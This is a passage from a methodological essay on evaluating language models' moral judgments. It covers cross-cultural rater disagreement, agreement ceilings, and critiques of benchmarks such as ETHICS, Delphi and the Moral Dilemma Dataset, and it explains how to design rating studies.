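Hendrycks and colleagues tested the ETHICS labels by having ten workers in India relabel each short everyday scenario in the test set. The Indian majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspects that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches. But the scenarios had already passed a consensus filter based on Western workers, and this filtering could produce a high match even between countries that differ considerably. Suppose two equally strict countries label the acts in the running example, with the cutoff at the average rating. Their labels will match on about 85% of all acts. If the builder keeps only acts that the first country rates at least two points from the cutoff, the match rises to about 99%, because an act rated 9 in one country can be rated 7 in the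 other and still count as "wrong".

The relabeling also needs a baseline, because a new panel of Western workers wouldn't have reproduced every label either. A more informative test would give an unfiltered random sample of scenarios to new raters in both countries.

*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Twenty-five university-educated employees of two Tehran hospitals rated everyday scenarios on features such as harm, illegality and moral appropriateness. Except for a feature called "socialness", these features clustered into the same three factors (norm violation, intention and social affect) as in an earlier American study. This shows that the features are related in similar ways in the two groups, not that the groups reach similar verdicts. If Iranians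 had rated every scenario two points less appropriate than Americans did, the correlations behind the factors would have been exactly the same. The factors could also stay the same if Iranians ranked the scenarios differently, as long as the scenarios they found less appropriate also seemed more harmful to them. The team had also dropped four of the original 150 scenarios as incompatible with Iranian culture, and those may have been among the most likely to show a difference.

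A direct comparison would correlate the scenarios' average ratings in one country with their average ratings in the other. Twenty-five raters per country could be enough, since in the running example their average rating for one act would have a standard error of only about 0.4 points. The bigger limitation is that staff from two hospitals can't represent Iran.

### Grouping raters by region or by moral profile

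In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of how offensive 4,554 English-language comments are, from 4,309 people in 21 countries. They grouped the raters into eight world regions and, for comparison, into six clusters based on their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between members and outsiders. A ratio above 1 means the group has a distinctive shared view.

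| Grouping | Range of ratios | Groups significantly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.00 to 1.36 | 6 (3 after correcting for multiple tests) |
| Six moral clusters | 0.75 to 1.46 | 1 |

Grouping raters by region identified groups with shared views more reliably than grouping them by moral cluster, although the most cohesive group was a moral cluster. In the cluster with a ratio of 0.75, members agreed with each other less than with outsiders, even though they had answered the questionnaire similarly. Neither grouping comes close to replacing individual raters, because agreement within groups, corrected for chance, ranged from only 0.07 to 0.18. Agreement was low partly because the team had deliberately chosen many divisive comments.

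Davani and colleagues also compared the regions' majority verdicts on each comment. On comments mentioning social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, the standard deviation of those verdicts averaged 0.47. Tossing a coin for each region would give about 0.46. Each comment had as few as three raters per region, so the majorities could differ this much by chance, even without cultural differences, if people in every region were evenly split.

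### What can pass for culture

A mistranslated item looks like a cultural difference in ranking. Yazdanpanah and colleagues had a bilingual speaker translate their Farsi scenarios back into English and found no major problems, but they still suspect that participants misread the Farsi word for "socialness" as describing a sociable person. Even a faithful translation can shift verdicts, as a paraphrase can. In the running example, the item-by-wording component is 0.06. If participants in each country see only one translation, and translations shift verdicts as much as paraphrases do, the country-by-item component will appear to be 0.11 instead of 0.05. Two countries would then seem to disagree about the order of 21% of pairs of acts instead of 15%.

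To check whether wording affects the results, a builder can commission two independent translations of each item and randomly assign them to raters within each country. If the two versions produce different rankings within a country, wording could explain similar differences between countries. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) avoids translation by using judgments collected separately in each of six languages. But if the scenarios also differ between languages, a researcher can't tell whether the people or the scenarios caused the verdicts to differ.

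Using only English doesn't solve the problem. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2 to 4% elsewhere. North Americans seem unlikely to have understood the English comments least, so raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. A short comprehension question would be a better check than asking people whether they understood.

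People can also use the same scale differently. Suppose people in two countries hold identical views, but those in one country avoid the ends of a 0-to-10 scale of wrongness, so that an 8 becomes 6.8 and a 2 becomes 3.2. That country will look lenient about serious wrongs and harsh about trivial ones, although it ranks the acts in the same order as the other. Asking "Which of these two acts is worse?" removes the scale, and a real difference in ranking should still appear.

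Answer options can also differ between countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), Americans could choose "morally wrong", whereas people elsewhere saw "morally unacceptable". Pew also surveyed people by phone, face to face or online, depending on the country. A dataset builder can measure how these differences affect answers by randomly assigning people in one country to different versions of the survey.

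Recruitment matters because education, age and religion affect verdicts within a country. In Pew's survey, 56% of Mexicans called using marijuana unacceptable, including 70% of those with less than a secondary education and 39% of the rest. A panel of educated Mexicans would look more like Spain (37%) than like Mexico as a whole. Online studies often recruit such panels. About a third of the participants in the trolley study by Awad and colleagues were young, college-educated men. If educated young people resemble each other across countries, these samples will understate cultural differences.

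Researchers can check how well their samples reflect each society by including a few questions from a nationally representative survey and comparing the answers. Eriksson and colleagues did this with a sample of mostly students. Their average answers for each society correlated with the representative data at 0.72 for freedom of choice and 0.81 for religious belief. Because the pass rate on an attention check varied widely between societies, they also repeated the analysis without the people who failed it, and the main results held.

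Some items work differently across groups even when the translation is perfect and the samples are comparable. One example is an item about keeping extra change from a cashier. Where cashiers have to make up any shortfall from their wages, keeping the change takes money from a worker. Elsewhere it may cost only the company. People in the two places could have identical values and still judge the act differently.

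Psychologists call the absence of such problems measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance, and test for it in stages. The weakest form requires the questions to group together in the same way in each country. A stronger form requires each question to be tied equally closely to the underlying attitude in every country. Comparing countries' averages also requires that people with the same underlying attitude give the same average answer to each question, whatever their country. Eriksson and colleagues advise caution in comparing societies on their scale of moral values because it met the first requirement but not all three.

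The usual test of an individual item matches people from two countries on their other answers and checks whether they still differ on that item. An examiner would probably drop an item that failed. In a moral dataset, though, failing indicates a country-by-item interaction, which may be exactly what the builder wants to measure. The test can flag the item about the extra change but can't show whether values or facts caused the difference. Asking raters who they think would bear the loss could show which. Eriksson and colleagues similarly asked why someone might disapprove of each behavior. The pattern of reasons was nearly the same in societies with high and low scores on the study's values scale (correlations of 0.88 to 0.96), which suggests that the behaviors meant much the same thing in both.

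### Which countries, and whether to use countries at all

If a company builds a system for use only in Kenya, Japan and Brazil, it can treat those countries as a fixed list. It can then report each country's verdicts and how they differ, without estimating how much countries vary in general. A claim about "people everywhere" requires treating the countries studied as a random sample of all countries, which takes many more countries and a defensible way of choosing them.

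Pew's data show that sampling only a few countries can give a very misleading estimate of how much countries differ. Across the 24 countries with complete data, the national averages over the nine behaviors have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The standard deviation is 3 points for Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden alone, and 30 points for Germany, Kenya and Indonesia. Even with all 24 countries, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from roughly 12 to 22 points, and leaving out Indonesia lowers the estimated country component by nearly a quarter.

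Generalizing from two countries to whole regions is even riskier. Awad and colleagues found that respondents in the United States were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person for five, while those in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Earlier studies that compared the United States with China or Japan may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

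The countries in a dataset are rarely chosen at random, and the selection affects the results. Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries but made the sample more Western. The new results correlated at only 0.60 with the old ones. Countries also aren't independent, since neighbors often share a language, a religion and a history, so ten European countries provide less information about the world's variety than ten scattered ones. Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for geographic and linguistic closeness, and their main findings held.

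Some social scientists object to treating nations as cultures, a habit they call "methodological nationalism", because a country often contains several cultures and a border sometimes divides one. Palikot and colleagues reply that borders shape people's lives, as the contrast between North and South Korea shows. They also repeated their analysis with seven cultural zones, 791 regions and 3,524 towns and other residential areas, and broadly the same topics stood out at every level (correlations above 0.92). This is weaker support for using nations than it seems, because any difference between countries also appears as a difference between the regions and towns inside them.

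Grouping people by religion wouldn't avoid the problem, because the moral views of people who share a religion also vary between countries. Evans and colleagues report that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians, the figure is 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden.

A builder can test the objection by recording each rater's region and religion as well as country, then adding region-by-item and religion-by-item terms to the model. If the region-by-item component is large, a national average combines groups with different views, and a label for "India" may describe few Indians well. *Common to Whom?* (2026) uses a simpler version of this test for everyday customs in India, checking first whether people agree within each of five regions and then whether the regions agree with each other. With only five raters per region, though,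 a split between two regions could easily come from who was recruited.

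## Calculating the agreement ceiling and checking claims of moral accuracy

When raters split over an item, a model can't match all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest expected score a model could get against a set of human labels, given how much those labels vary. Most datasets have several ceilings, because predicting one person's rating is harder than predicting a national average. Developers often compare a model's score with the agreement between two raters, which is usually lower than all of these ceilings.

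### Four correlations from one set of components

In the running example, a single rating has a variance of 1.00. Suppose an analyst correlates two sets of ratings across the same acts. Anything that shifts every rating in a set by the same amount has no effect on the correlation. This removes the country's overall harshness, the rater's strictness, the average effect of the wording and the rater-by-wording component, whose variances add up to 0.10. The expected correlation is the variance the two sets share, divided by the remaining 0.90.

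| Two sets of ratings from | Shared variance | Expected correlation | Best correlation for a model that knows the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person twice, same wording | 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two people in one country, same wording | 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Two people in two countries, same wording | 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Two people in two countries, different wordings | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

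The last column is higher because both raters' scores contain private opinions and noise, while a model's predictions can be free of both. If a model predicts only the part of the judgment that raters share, its correlation with one rater's scores is the square root of the correlation between two raters. A model that exactly predicted a country's average rating of each act would therefore correlate with a single rater at 0.75, although two raters correlate at only 0.57. A model that scores 0.65 exceeds the human figure of 0.57 but is still below the 0.75 ceiling.

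Even a person's agreement with their own earlier answers, 0.76, isn't a ceiling on how well their answers can be predicted. Someone who knew Rater 3's settled views perfectly could predict Rater 3's next answers at 0.87. Rater 3's previous answers are a worse predictor because they include slips and the effects of passing moods.

### The yes-or-no case

Suppose raters judge only whether each act in a dataset is wrong. The population splits 90 to 10 on half the items and 60 to 40 on the other half. Two randomly chosen raters agree on an item if both give the majority answer or both give the minority answer. That happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time on the first kind of item and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on the second, or 67% overall.

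A model that always gives the population's majority verdict matches a randomly chosen rater 90% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second, so it scores 75% overall. If the label is instead the majority vote of five raters, the same model scores about 84%, because five raters reproduce a 90/10 majority 99% of the time and a 60/40 majority 68% of the time.

| Who answers | Match with one rater | Match with a five-person majority |
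|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 67% | 71% |
| A new panel of five, by majority | 71% | 77% |
| A model that always gives the population majority | 75% | 84% |

The model scores higher than another rater in both columns, and higher than a new panel of five. It needs no insight that the raters lack, because its answers are the raters' own opinions with the dissent and sampling error removed. Whenever the majority is morally mistaken, the model is too, so exceeding human agreement does not show that the model has better moral judgment.

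An analyst can easily overstate the human score by comparing each rater with the majority vote of five people, including that rater. This raises the score from 71% to 80% because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

Pairwise agreement also doesn't determine the ceiling. For a question with two answers, if a share A of rater pairs agree, the best possible score against one rater lies between A and 0.5 + √((A − 0.5)/2). With 67% agreement, the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. It is 67% if about a third of the items are unanimous and raters split evenly on the rest, where no model can do better than chance. It is 79% if every item splits 79 to 21. Narrowing the range requires knowing how the splits vary from item to item, which takes more than two raters per item.

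### Why correlations with averages run high

Averaging over raters cancels private opinions and noise, so an average is easier to predict than an individual. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, shows how quickly this happens. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of n people should correlate at:

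nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The highest correlation a model could reach with one panel's average is the square root of that figure. In the running example, r is 0.57 for people in one country.

| Raters per panel | Correlation between two panels' averages | Best correlation for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The raters agree with each other no more in the last row than in the first. The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable. Adding raters from one country only brings the panel's verdict closer to that country's overall verdict.

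The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-3.5's ratings with the average ratings of human participants. According to Schröder and colleagues, the comparison covered 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to serious harm, and the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a forum summary of such studies, describes the prompt as an instruction, four example scenarios drawn at random from sixteen held-out ones, and then the new scenario.

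A correlation of 0.95 is good, but less remarkable than it sounds. In the running example, the average of about seven people would correlate at 0.95 with the average of their whole country. If 30 people had rated each scenario, the average of a second panel of 30 would have correlated at 0.98 with the average of the first. The wide range of scenarios also raises the correlation. If the model's predictions were only half as spread out and its errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to about 0.84.

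Correlations are also unaffected by differences in level and scale. The original three-person panel's average ratings for the penny, the extra change, the elevator and the wallet were 2, 4, 6 and 8. A model that scored them 0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5 would correlate perfectly with those averages, even though each score would be off by 0.5 or 1.5 points.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 with average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations correlated highly with people's but differed clearly on 52 of them. The correlation shows that the models ranked the situations in roughly the same order as people did, which is enough for some uses, such as picking the worst of several acts. A system that refuses requests above a fixed score also needs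 the scores themselves to be right.

Reworded scenarios expose a further weakness, since models that matched people's averages almost perfectly often missed small edits that reversed the human verdict.

### Delphi's 92.8 percent

Most published claims use accuracy instead of correlation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with some reference standard. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a particular reference.

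One of the most prominent accuracy figures is for Delphi, a model trained to issue moral verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wrote in their preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, that it "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), is more careful. It describes the predictions as matching crowdworkers' labels, and the team releases the data without endorsing the judgments as right.

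The 92.8% comes from a test in which Delphi answered 1,000 questions in its own words, such as "it's rude". Three crowdworkers then judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. It is easier for an answer to pass this check than to match a label written by someone who hadn't seen the answer. More than one answer to the same question can be plausible, so raters' disagreement about the single best verdict doesn't limit this score in the usual way.

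The majority vote also raises the figure. If every answer had the same chance of approval, about 84% per crowdworker, then 92.8% of answers would win a majority of three. Answers surely vary in how acceptable they are, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the 92.8% figure doesn't mean 92.8% of people accept a typical answer.

Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi only with other models, not with people. Their results show that Delphi did better than those models, but not how close it came to the best possible score. A fair test would mix Delphi's answers with the original human answers, hide which is which, and ask the same crowdworkers to assess both. Delphi would be almost at the human level if they approved 94% of the human answers, but its rejection rate would be about seven times the human rate if they approved 99%.

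GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with examples in its prompt. Showing it how the dataset's questions and answers work removed most of its apparent deficit relative to Delphi, which had trained on the dataset. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, so its gap to Delphi could also come partly from unfamiliarity with the dataset's conventions. All these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

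Delphi's dataset contains 1.7 million judgments, but many are automatically generated variations of others. The team turned statements into their opposites, rewrote them as questions and added contexts. If variants of one judgment end up in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognizing them. Delphi scored 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples and 93.2% after training on all of them. Much of its success therefore came from what the underlying model had already learned, or from the many easy items.

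The team used a better design on a smaller set of difficult questions from users of Delphi's public demo. Five people judged each question. The team reported accuracy separately for questions on which all five agreed and questions on which they didn't, so readers can apply a different ceiling to each group. For example, if the population splits 60/40 on a question, even a model that gives the population's majority verdict would match a five-person majority only 68% of the time.

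### Scores on ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that models were "well below the performance ceiling" on ETHICS, but they didn't estimate that ceiling. The nearest thing to an estimate was the 93.9% match between the labels and a majority of ten Indian workers, which covers only the short everyday scenarios. RoBERTa-large, the best model in the category that includes these scenarios, scored 90.4%, but that score also covers long Reddit posts, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much room was left for improvement.

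The ETHICS average is also hard to interpret because it combines categories with different ceilings. In three of the five categories, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly. If labels were reliable enough for an ideal model to match 95% of them, and mismatches fell at random, that model would get full credit on only 81% of four-question groups. In a category that scores each answer separately, it would get 95%.

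The dataset also has a "Hard Test", built from examples that two small models tended to get wrong. This selection removes items that a model can solve from superficial cues, but it also tends to collect mistaken labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the filtering model gives the right verdict on 90% of items, whether or not the label is right. The model will disagree with the label on 14% of items, and the label will be wrong on about a third of those. The ceiling would be 95% on all the items but only 68% on the ones selected as hard. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the normal test set an additional round of checking for consensus, so the two sets are more likely to differ in label quality.

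On the 500 items that Machidon and colleagues relabeled in 2026, the best models matched the majority of three raters 88 to 89% of the time, and pairs of raters matched each other 88% of the time. If the raters are a random draw from some population, 88% pairwise agreement is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 88% to 99% against a three-person majority. The models could therefore be at the ceiling or ten points below it, so the similar rates don't show that they have reached human level or have no room to improve.

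Collecting more ratings on the same items, particularly those where the models and the majority differ, can test whether the models' apparent mistakes are real. If a new panel of twenty people sides with the models on half of those items, many of the apparent mistakes were due to which three people happened to be on the original panel.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* does not assign each dilemma a single label. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset, drawn from the paper's collection of Reddit dilemmas, contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma. A language model first rewrote each post to remove the forum's style. The team then asked a model three times whether the rewritten post seemed to come from that forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it never answered yes.

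The researchers asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the conduct acceptable. For instance, if 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 0.30. Among individual models, the GPT models had the smallest average gap, at 0.25, and a panel that mixed several models reached 0.22. Giving a model a sampled age and gender to imitate didn't improve on the plain GPT models. The models came close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the gap widened as consensus fell. Near an even split, it was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel.

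Two hypothetical models help interpret these figures. The first answers exactly as randomly drawn commenters would, so it differs from the 32 people only by chance. The second always gives the majority verdict.

| Share of people behind the majority verdict | Expected gap, answers like random commenters | Expected gap, always gives the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 85% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
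| 75% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| **Average** | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The best achievable gap is therefore about 0.08, not zero, and the real models' gaps were much larger. So the paper is right that they fail to reproduce the spread of human opinion. However, the gap would also widen steeply as consensus falls for a model that always gives the majority verdict, so the widening alone can't show that models understand contested dilemmas less well. If the bands of consensus are roughly equal in size, as the paper reports, the best individual models did about as well on average as this hypothetical model would.

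For a developer who wants the population's majority verdict, the relevant measure is how often the model's usual answer matches the majority's, rather than the gap. The paper gives a reason for concern here too, because even the best models often settled on one answer to ambiguous dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Some of the gap may come from the retelling. People judged the original posts, while the models judged retold versions, and other research has found that retelling such posts can change about a quarter of models' verdicts. Collecting a few hundred new human judgments of the retold versions would show how much the retelling contributes to the gap.

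The paper also compares the reasons people and models gave, using a list of 60 values. The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 81.6% of their mentions, while the ten most common in people's reasons made up only 35.2%. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference is to be expected, because about 32 different people explained each human verdict, while each model's answers all come from one source.

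To bring the models closer to people, the team developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, such as family or work, the method starts from how often people mention each value. It then draws a random profile of values from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that vary around a chosen average. The model is prompted to reason from that profile, and repeating this with new profiles produces more varied verdicts. According to the paper, the method improved alignment by 64.3% and increased the diversity of values by 13.1%.

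If the first figure means that an average gap of 0.25 shrank by 64.3%, about 0.09 would remain. The method would then do almost as well as answering like randomly drawn commenters, a result impressive enough to need checking. The profiles come from people's explanations, so the team would need to estimate them from one set of dilemmas and test the method on another.

### A fairer comparison with people

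*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges of software, presents a method that would also suit moral datasets. It reanalyzes three datasets in which people rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. None of these tasks is moral, so the results don't transfer, but the same problems occur in moral datasets.

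Studies usually compare a model with the median of all the human ratings, but compare humans with each other individually, which gives the model the easier task. He et al. instead compare each rater with the median of the others, separately for items with high, partial and low consensus. The table shows agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on how well 400 descriptions, each rated by six people, explained the reason for a change.

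| Descriptions | GPT-4 and the median | Individual humans with each other | Held-out human and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| High consensus | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial consensus | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Low consensus | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 outperforms people overall in the usual comparison, and by a wide margin on contested descriptions. When compared with the held-out human, it scores slightly lower overall, and its lead on contested descriptions shrinks to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. The human scores of 1.00 should also be interpreted cautiously, because the high-consensus group consists of descriptions that all six people rated identically.

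Selection also distorts the low-consensus group. Suppose an analyst calls a moral item contested whenever two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. By construction, those two raters never agree on a contested item. Anyone else, even someone tossing a coin, will match a randomly chosen one of the two half the time and so seem to outperform them.

He and colleagues tested for this by putting a human in the model's place. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging whether a summary was adequate. But when two raters' disagreement determined which summaries counted as contested, the third rater outscored those two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, led by only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python. With six raters, the team could use a cleaner method, with three raters determining which items were contested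 and the other three providing the ratings for comparison. GPT-4's lead on contested descriptions of code changes then dropped to 0.03.

The best model from each original study scored below the held-out humans on all three datasets, although the difference on readability could be due to chance. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better.

Human-Ceiling Agreement, the single score proposed in the study, measures how far a model's ratings are from those of individual people, on a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the typical distance between two people. Items count more when people agree on them. In the paper's example, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0.

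Despite its name, this measure allows scores above 1. A model that answers 4 on the second item is on average a third of a point from the raters, who are on average two-thirds of a point from each other. He and colleagues therefore warn that a score above 1 needn't mean better judgment. The measure also gives little or no weight to contested items, which may be the reason for building a moral dataset. For a dataset built for that reason, the separate results for each level of consensus are more useful.

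### When a score exceeds the ceiling

A model can score above pairwise human agreement without doing anything unusual. Scoring above a correctly calculated ceiling is unusual, and a developer should find out why it happened before treating it as a success. The first explanation to rule out is chance. In the yes-or-no example, the ideal model's expected score on a 500-item test is 84%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain a score of 86% but not one of 95%.

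A higher score may mean that the model has seen the answers. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 evaluations relied on fixed sets of test cases, which newer models may have encountered in training. Leakage can raise a model's score past the ceiling because memorized labels include the chance effects of which raters voted, which can't be predicted from knowledge of the population. In the GPT-3.5 study, the researchers checked for leakage by giving the model the beginnings of test material and examining how it completed them. This test can detect memorized text, but a model could also have learned the published ratings without being able to reproduce the scenarios. New scenarios with new raters give better evidence. Developers can help by stating what a model was trained on, as Jiang and colleagues did when they reported that Delphi's training data included short ETHICS scenarios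 but not the long ones.

The model and the raters may also share a bias. Suppose a dataset is meant to capture the verdict of people everywhere, but its labels come from 30 people in one country who saw only one wording of each item. In the running example, a model that predicted the worldwide verdict perfectly would correlate with these labels at only 0.87. A model that had learned the country's particular views and its reactions to the wording could reach 0.99, despite being worse at the intended task. Raters who consult a chatbot before answering can create a similar problem, since part of the agreement is then between two models.

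Some labels can be predicted from clues that have little to do with moral judgment. In the short ETHICS scenarios, the acts written to be clearly wrong may differ in style from the rest. A crude model that averaged word meanings and ignored word order scored 62.9% on everyday morality, where guessing gives 50%, but 44.0% on the Hard Test. Words such as "stole" legitimately indicate that an act is wrong, so not all of the 12.9 points above chance came from artifacts. Still, a model can learn to match the writer's intended label more reliably than any group of readers' votes would.

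The remaining possibility is that the ceiling is too low. An analyst may have based it on pairwise agreement, calculated it from harder items than those in the test, or included careless raters. If one rater in five answers at random, human agreement falls, and a model that predicts the careful majority will seem to surpass people. Recalculating the ceiling without the suspected raters shows how much they lower it, although this can exclude people who sincerely disagree.

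### A checklist for claims of moral accuracy

1. Find out exactly what the model had to match. It could be one person's vote, a majority of three, an average of 30, or raters' approval of an answer they had already seen.
2. Check who gave the labels and in how many wordings. A claim about "human morality" needs more than one country's crowdworkers.
3. Look for a human score against the same labels, with each person's own vote excluded. A comparison between the model's match with an average and people's match with each other favors the model.
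4. Ask how the authors calculated the ceiling. If they give only pairwise agreement on a two-answer question, work out the range of possible ceilings from the formula above.
5. See how the items were chosen and whether scores appear separately for agreed and contested items. The people who determine which items are contested shouldn't also supply the human baseline.
6. If the result is a correlation, look for the average error in points and the spread of the items.
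7. Compare the score with simple alternatives, such as giving the most common label every time.
8. Check whether the model could have seen the test, and give more weight to results on new items.
9. Look for an interval around both the model's score and the ceiling. A gap of two points on 500 items may be nothing.
10. Replace "correct" with "matches these raters" and see whether the claim still supports the conclusion its authors draw.

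## Deciding how many raters, items, wordings and countries to use

Thirty raters from one country can reproduce that country's average verdicts almost exactly but poorly predict what people elsewhere think. A D study based on a small pilot can show how large this prediction error is before anyone pays for the full set of ratings.

### Two coefficients

Suppose R raters each judge every act once, in one wording, and the raters are spread evenly over C countries and W wordings. An act's average rating is its universe score plus whatever remains of the other effects after averaging. Averaging n independent effects divides their variance by n, so the error that can change the order of the acts is:

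relative error = σ²(country-by-item)/C + σ²(item-by-wording)/W + [σ²(rater-by-item) + σ²(occasion noise)]/R

Now imagine collecting the whole dataset twice, with new countries, wordings and raters the second time. The two sets of averages share only the item effects, so their covariance is σ²(item). Each set has a variance of σ²(item) plus the relative error. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation to expect between the two sets, which is the generalizability coefficient:

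generalizability coefficient = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + relative error]

The other components shift every act by the same amount. They don't affect the order of the acts, but they do affect how high the averages are:

absolute error = relative error + σ²(country)/C + σ²(wording)/W + [σ²(rater) + σ²(rater-by-wording)]/R

Replacing the relative error with the absolute error in the coefficient gives the index of dependability.

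The generalizability coefficient is enough when only the order of the acts matters, as when a builder wants to know which of two acts is worse or correlates a model's scores with people's. The index of dependability is the right choice when the level of the ratings matters, as when a builder sets a cutoff at 5, measures average error in points, or compares the ratings with those from another panel.

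The distinction holds only if the same raters judge every act. In a sparse dataset, where different raters judge different acts, the relative error also includes the rater and rater-by-wording components, unless the analyst estimates each rater's strictness and subtracts it.

### The running example as a D study

With five raters, one country and one wording, the relative error is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.39/5, or 0.188. The coefficient is 0.40/0.588, or 0.68. The table compares this design with others. Its last column is the square root of the absolute error, converted to points on the 0-to-10 scale.

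| Raters | Countries | Wordings | Generalizability coefficient | Index of dependability | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 4 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.7 |

Fifty raters from one country who all read the same wording do little better than five, and no number of them exceeds a reliability of 0.78. The country's view of each act and the wording used to describe it contribute 0.11 of error that more raters can't reduce. Spreading sixty raters over four countries and three wordings, with each rater reading only one wording, cuts that error to 0.0325. Five raters would reach 0.80 if each came from a different country and read a different wording, but that design would be useless as a G study because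 it couldn't separate the effects of country, wording and rater.

Even with a coefficient of 0.91, many individual labels remain uncertain. If an act's true worldwide average is 5.5 and the cutoff is 5, fifty raters in one country with one wording would put its average below the cutoff about 33% of the time. The sixty spread-out raters would do so about 22% of the time.

Adding raters sometimes reduces error more than adding wordings or countries. With six raters in one country and one wording, doubling the raters lowers the relative error by 0.033. Spreading the six over two wordings lowers it by 0.030, and over two countries by 0.025. With ten raters, doubling lowers it by only 0.020, so adding a second wording or country reduces the error more.

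Different components could reverse the result. Suppose the country-by-item and item-by-wording components were only 0.01 each, and the 0.09 removed from them were instead lasting disagreement between individuals. Fifty raters in one country with one wording would then reach 0.93, while twelve raters spread over four countries and three wordings would reach 0.90. With the original components, the same designs reach 0.77 and 0.86.

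The design also depends on what the builder wants the labels to measure. If they are meant to record how people in one country judge each item, the country-by-item component becomes signal, and fifty local raters reach 0.87 with one wording or 0.94 with three. Adding raters from other countries would then make the labels worse.

### More raters per item or more items

Neither coefficient includes the number of items, because both describe how well a design distinguishes between acts. The number of items matters when the ratings are used to compare models. A fixed budget then forces a choice between many items with few ratings each and fewer items with many ratings each.

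In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice with two artificial models built from real human ratings. Model A gives a fresh draw of human ratings. Model B does the same, but random answers replace a fraction of its ratings (30% in the main results), so it is worse by construction. The team then looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a significance test would detect the difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

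Earlier simulations drew new raters for every item, which assumes that each person judges only one. Pandita and colleagues compared this with keeping each person's answers together across items. In DICES-350, where the same 123 people judged every conversation, keeping answers together raised the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings from 0.019 to 0.045. When the difference between the models was subtler (20% random answers), accuracy reached significance with 25,000 ratings if the simulation didn't track raters across items, but not even with 50,000 if it did.

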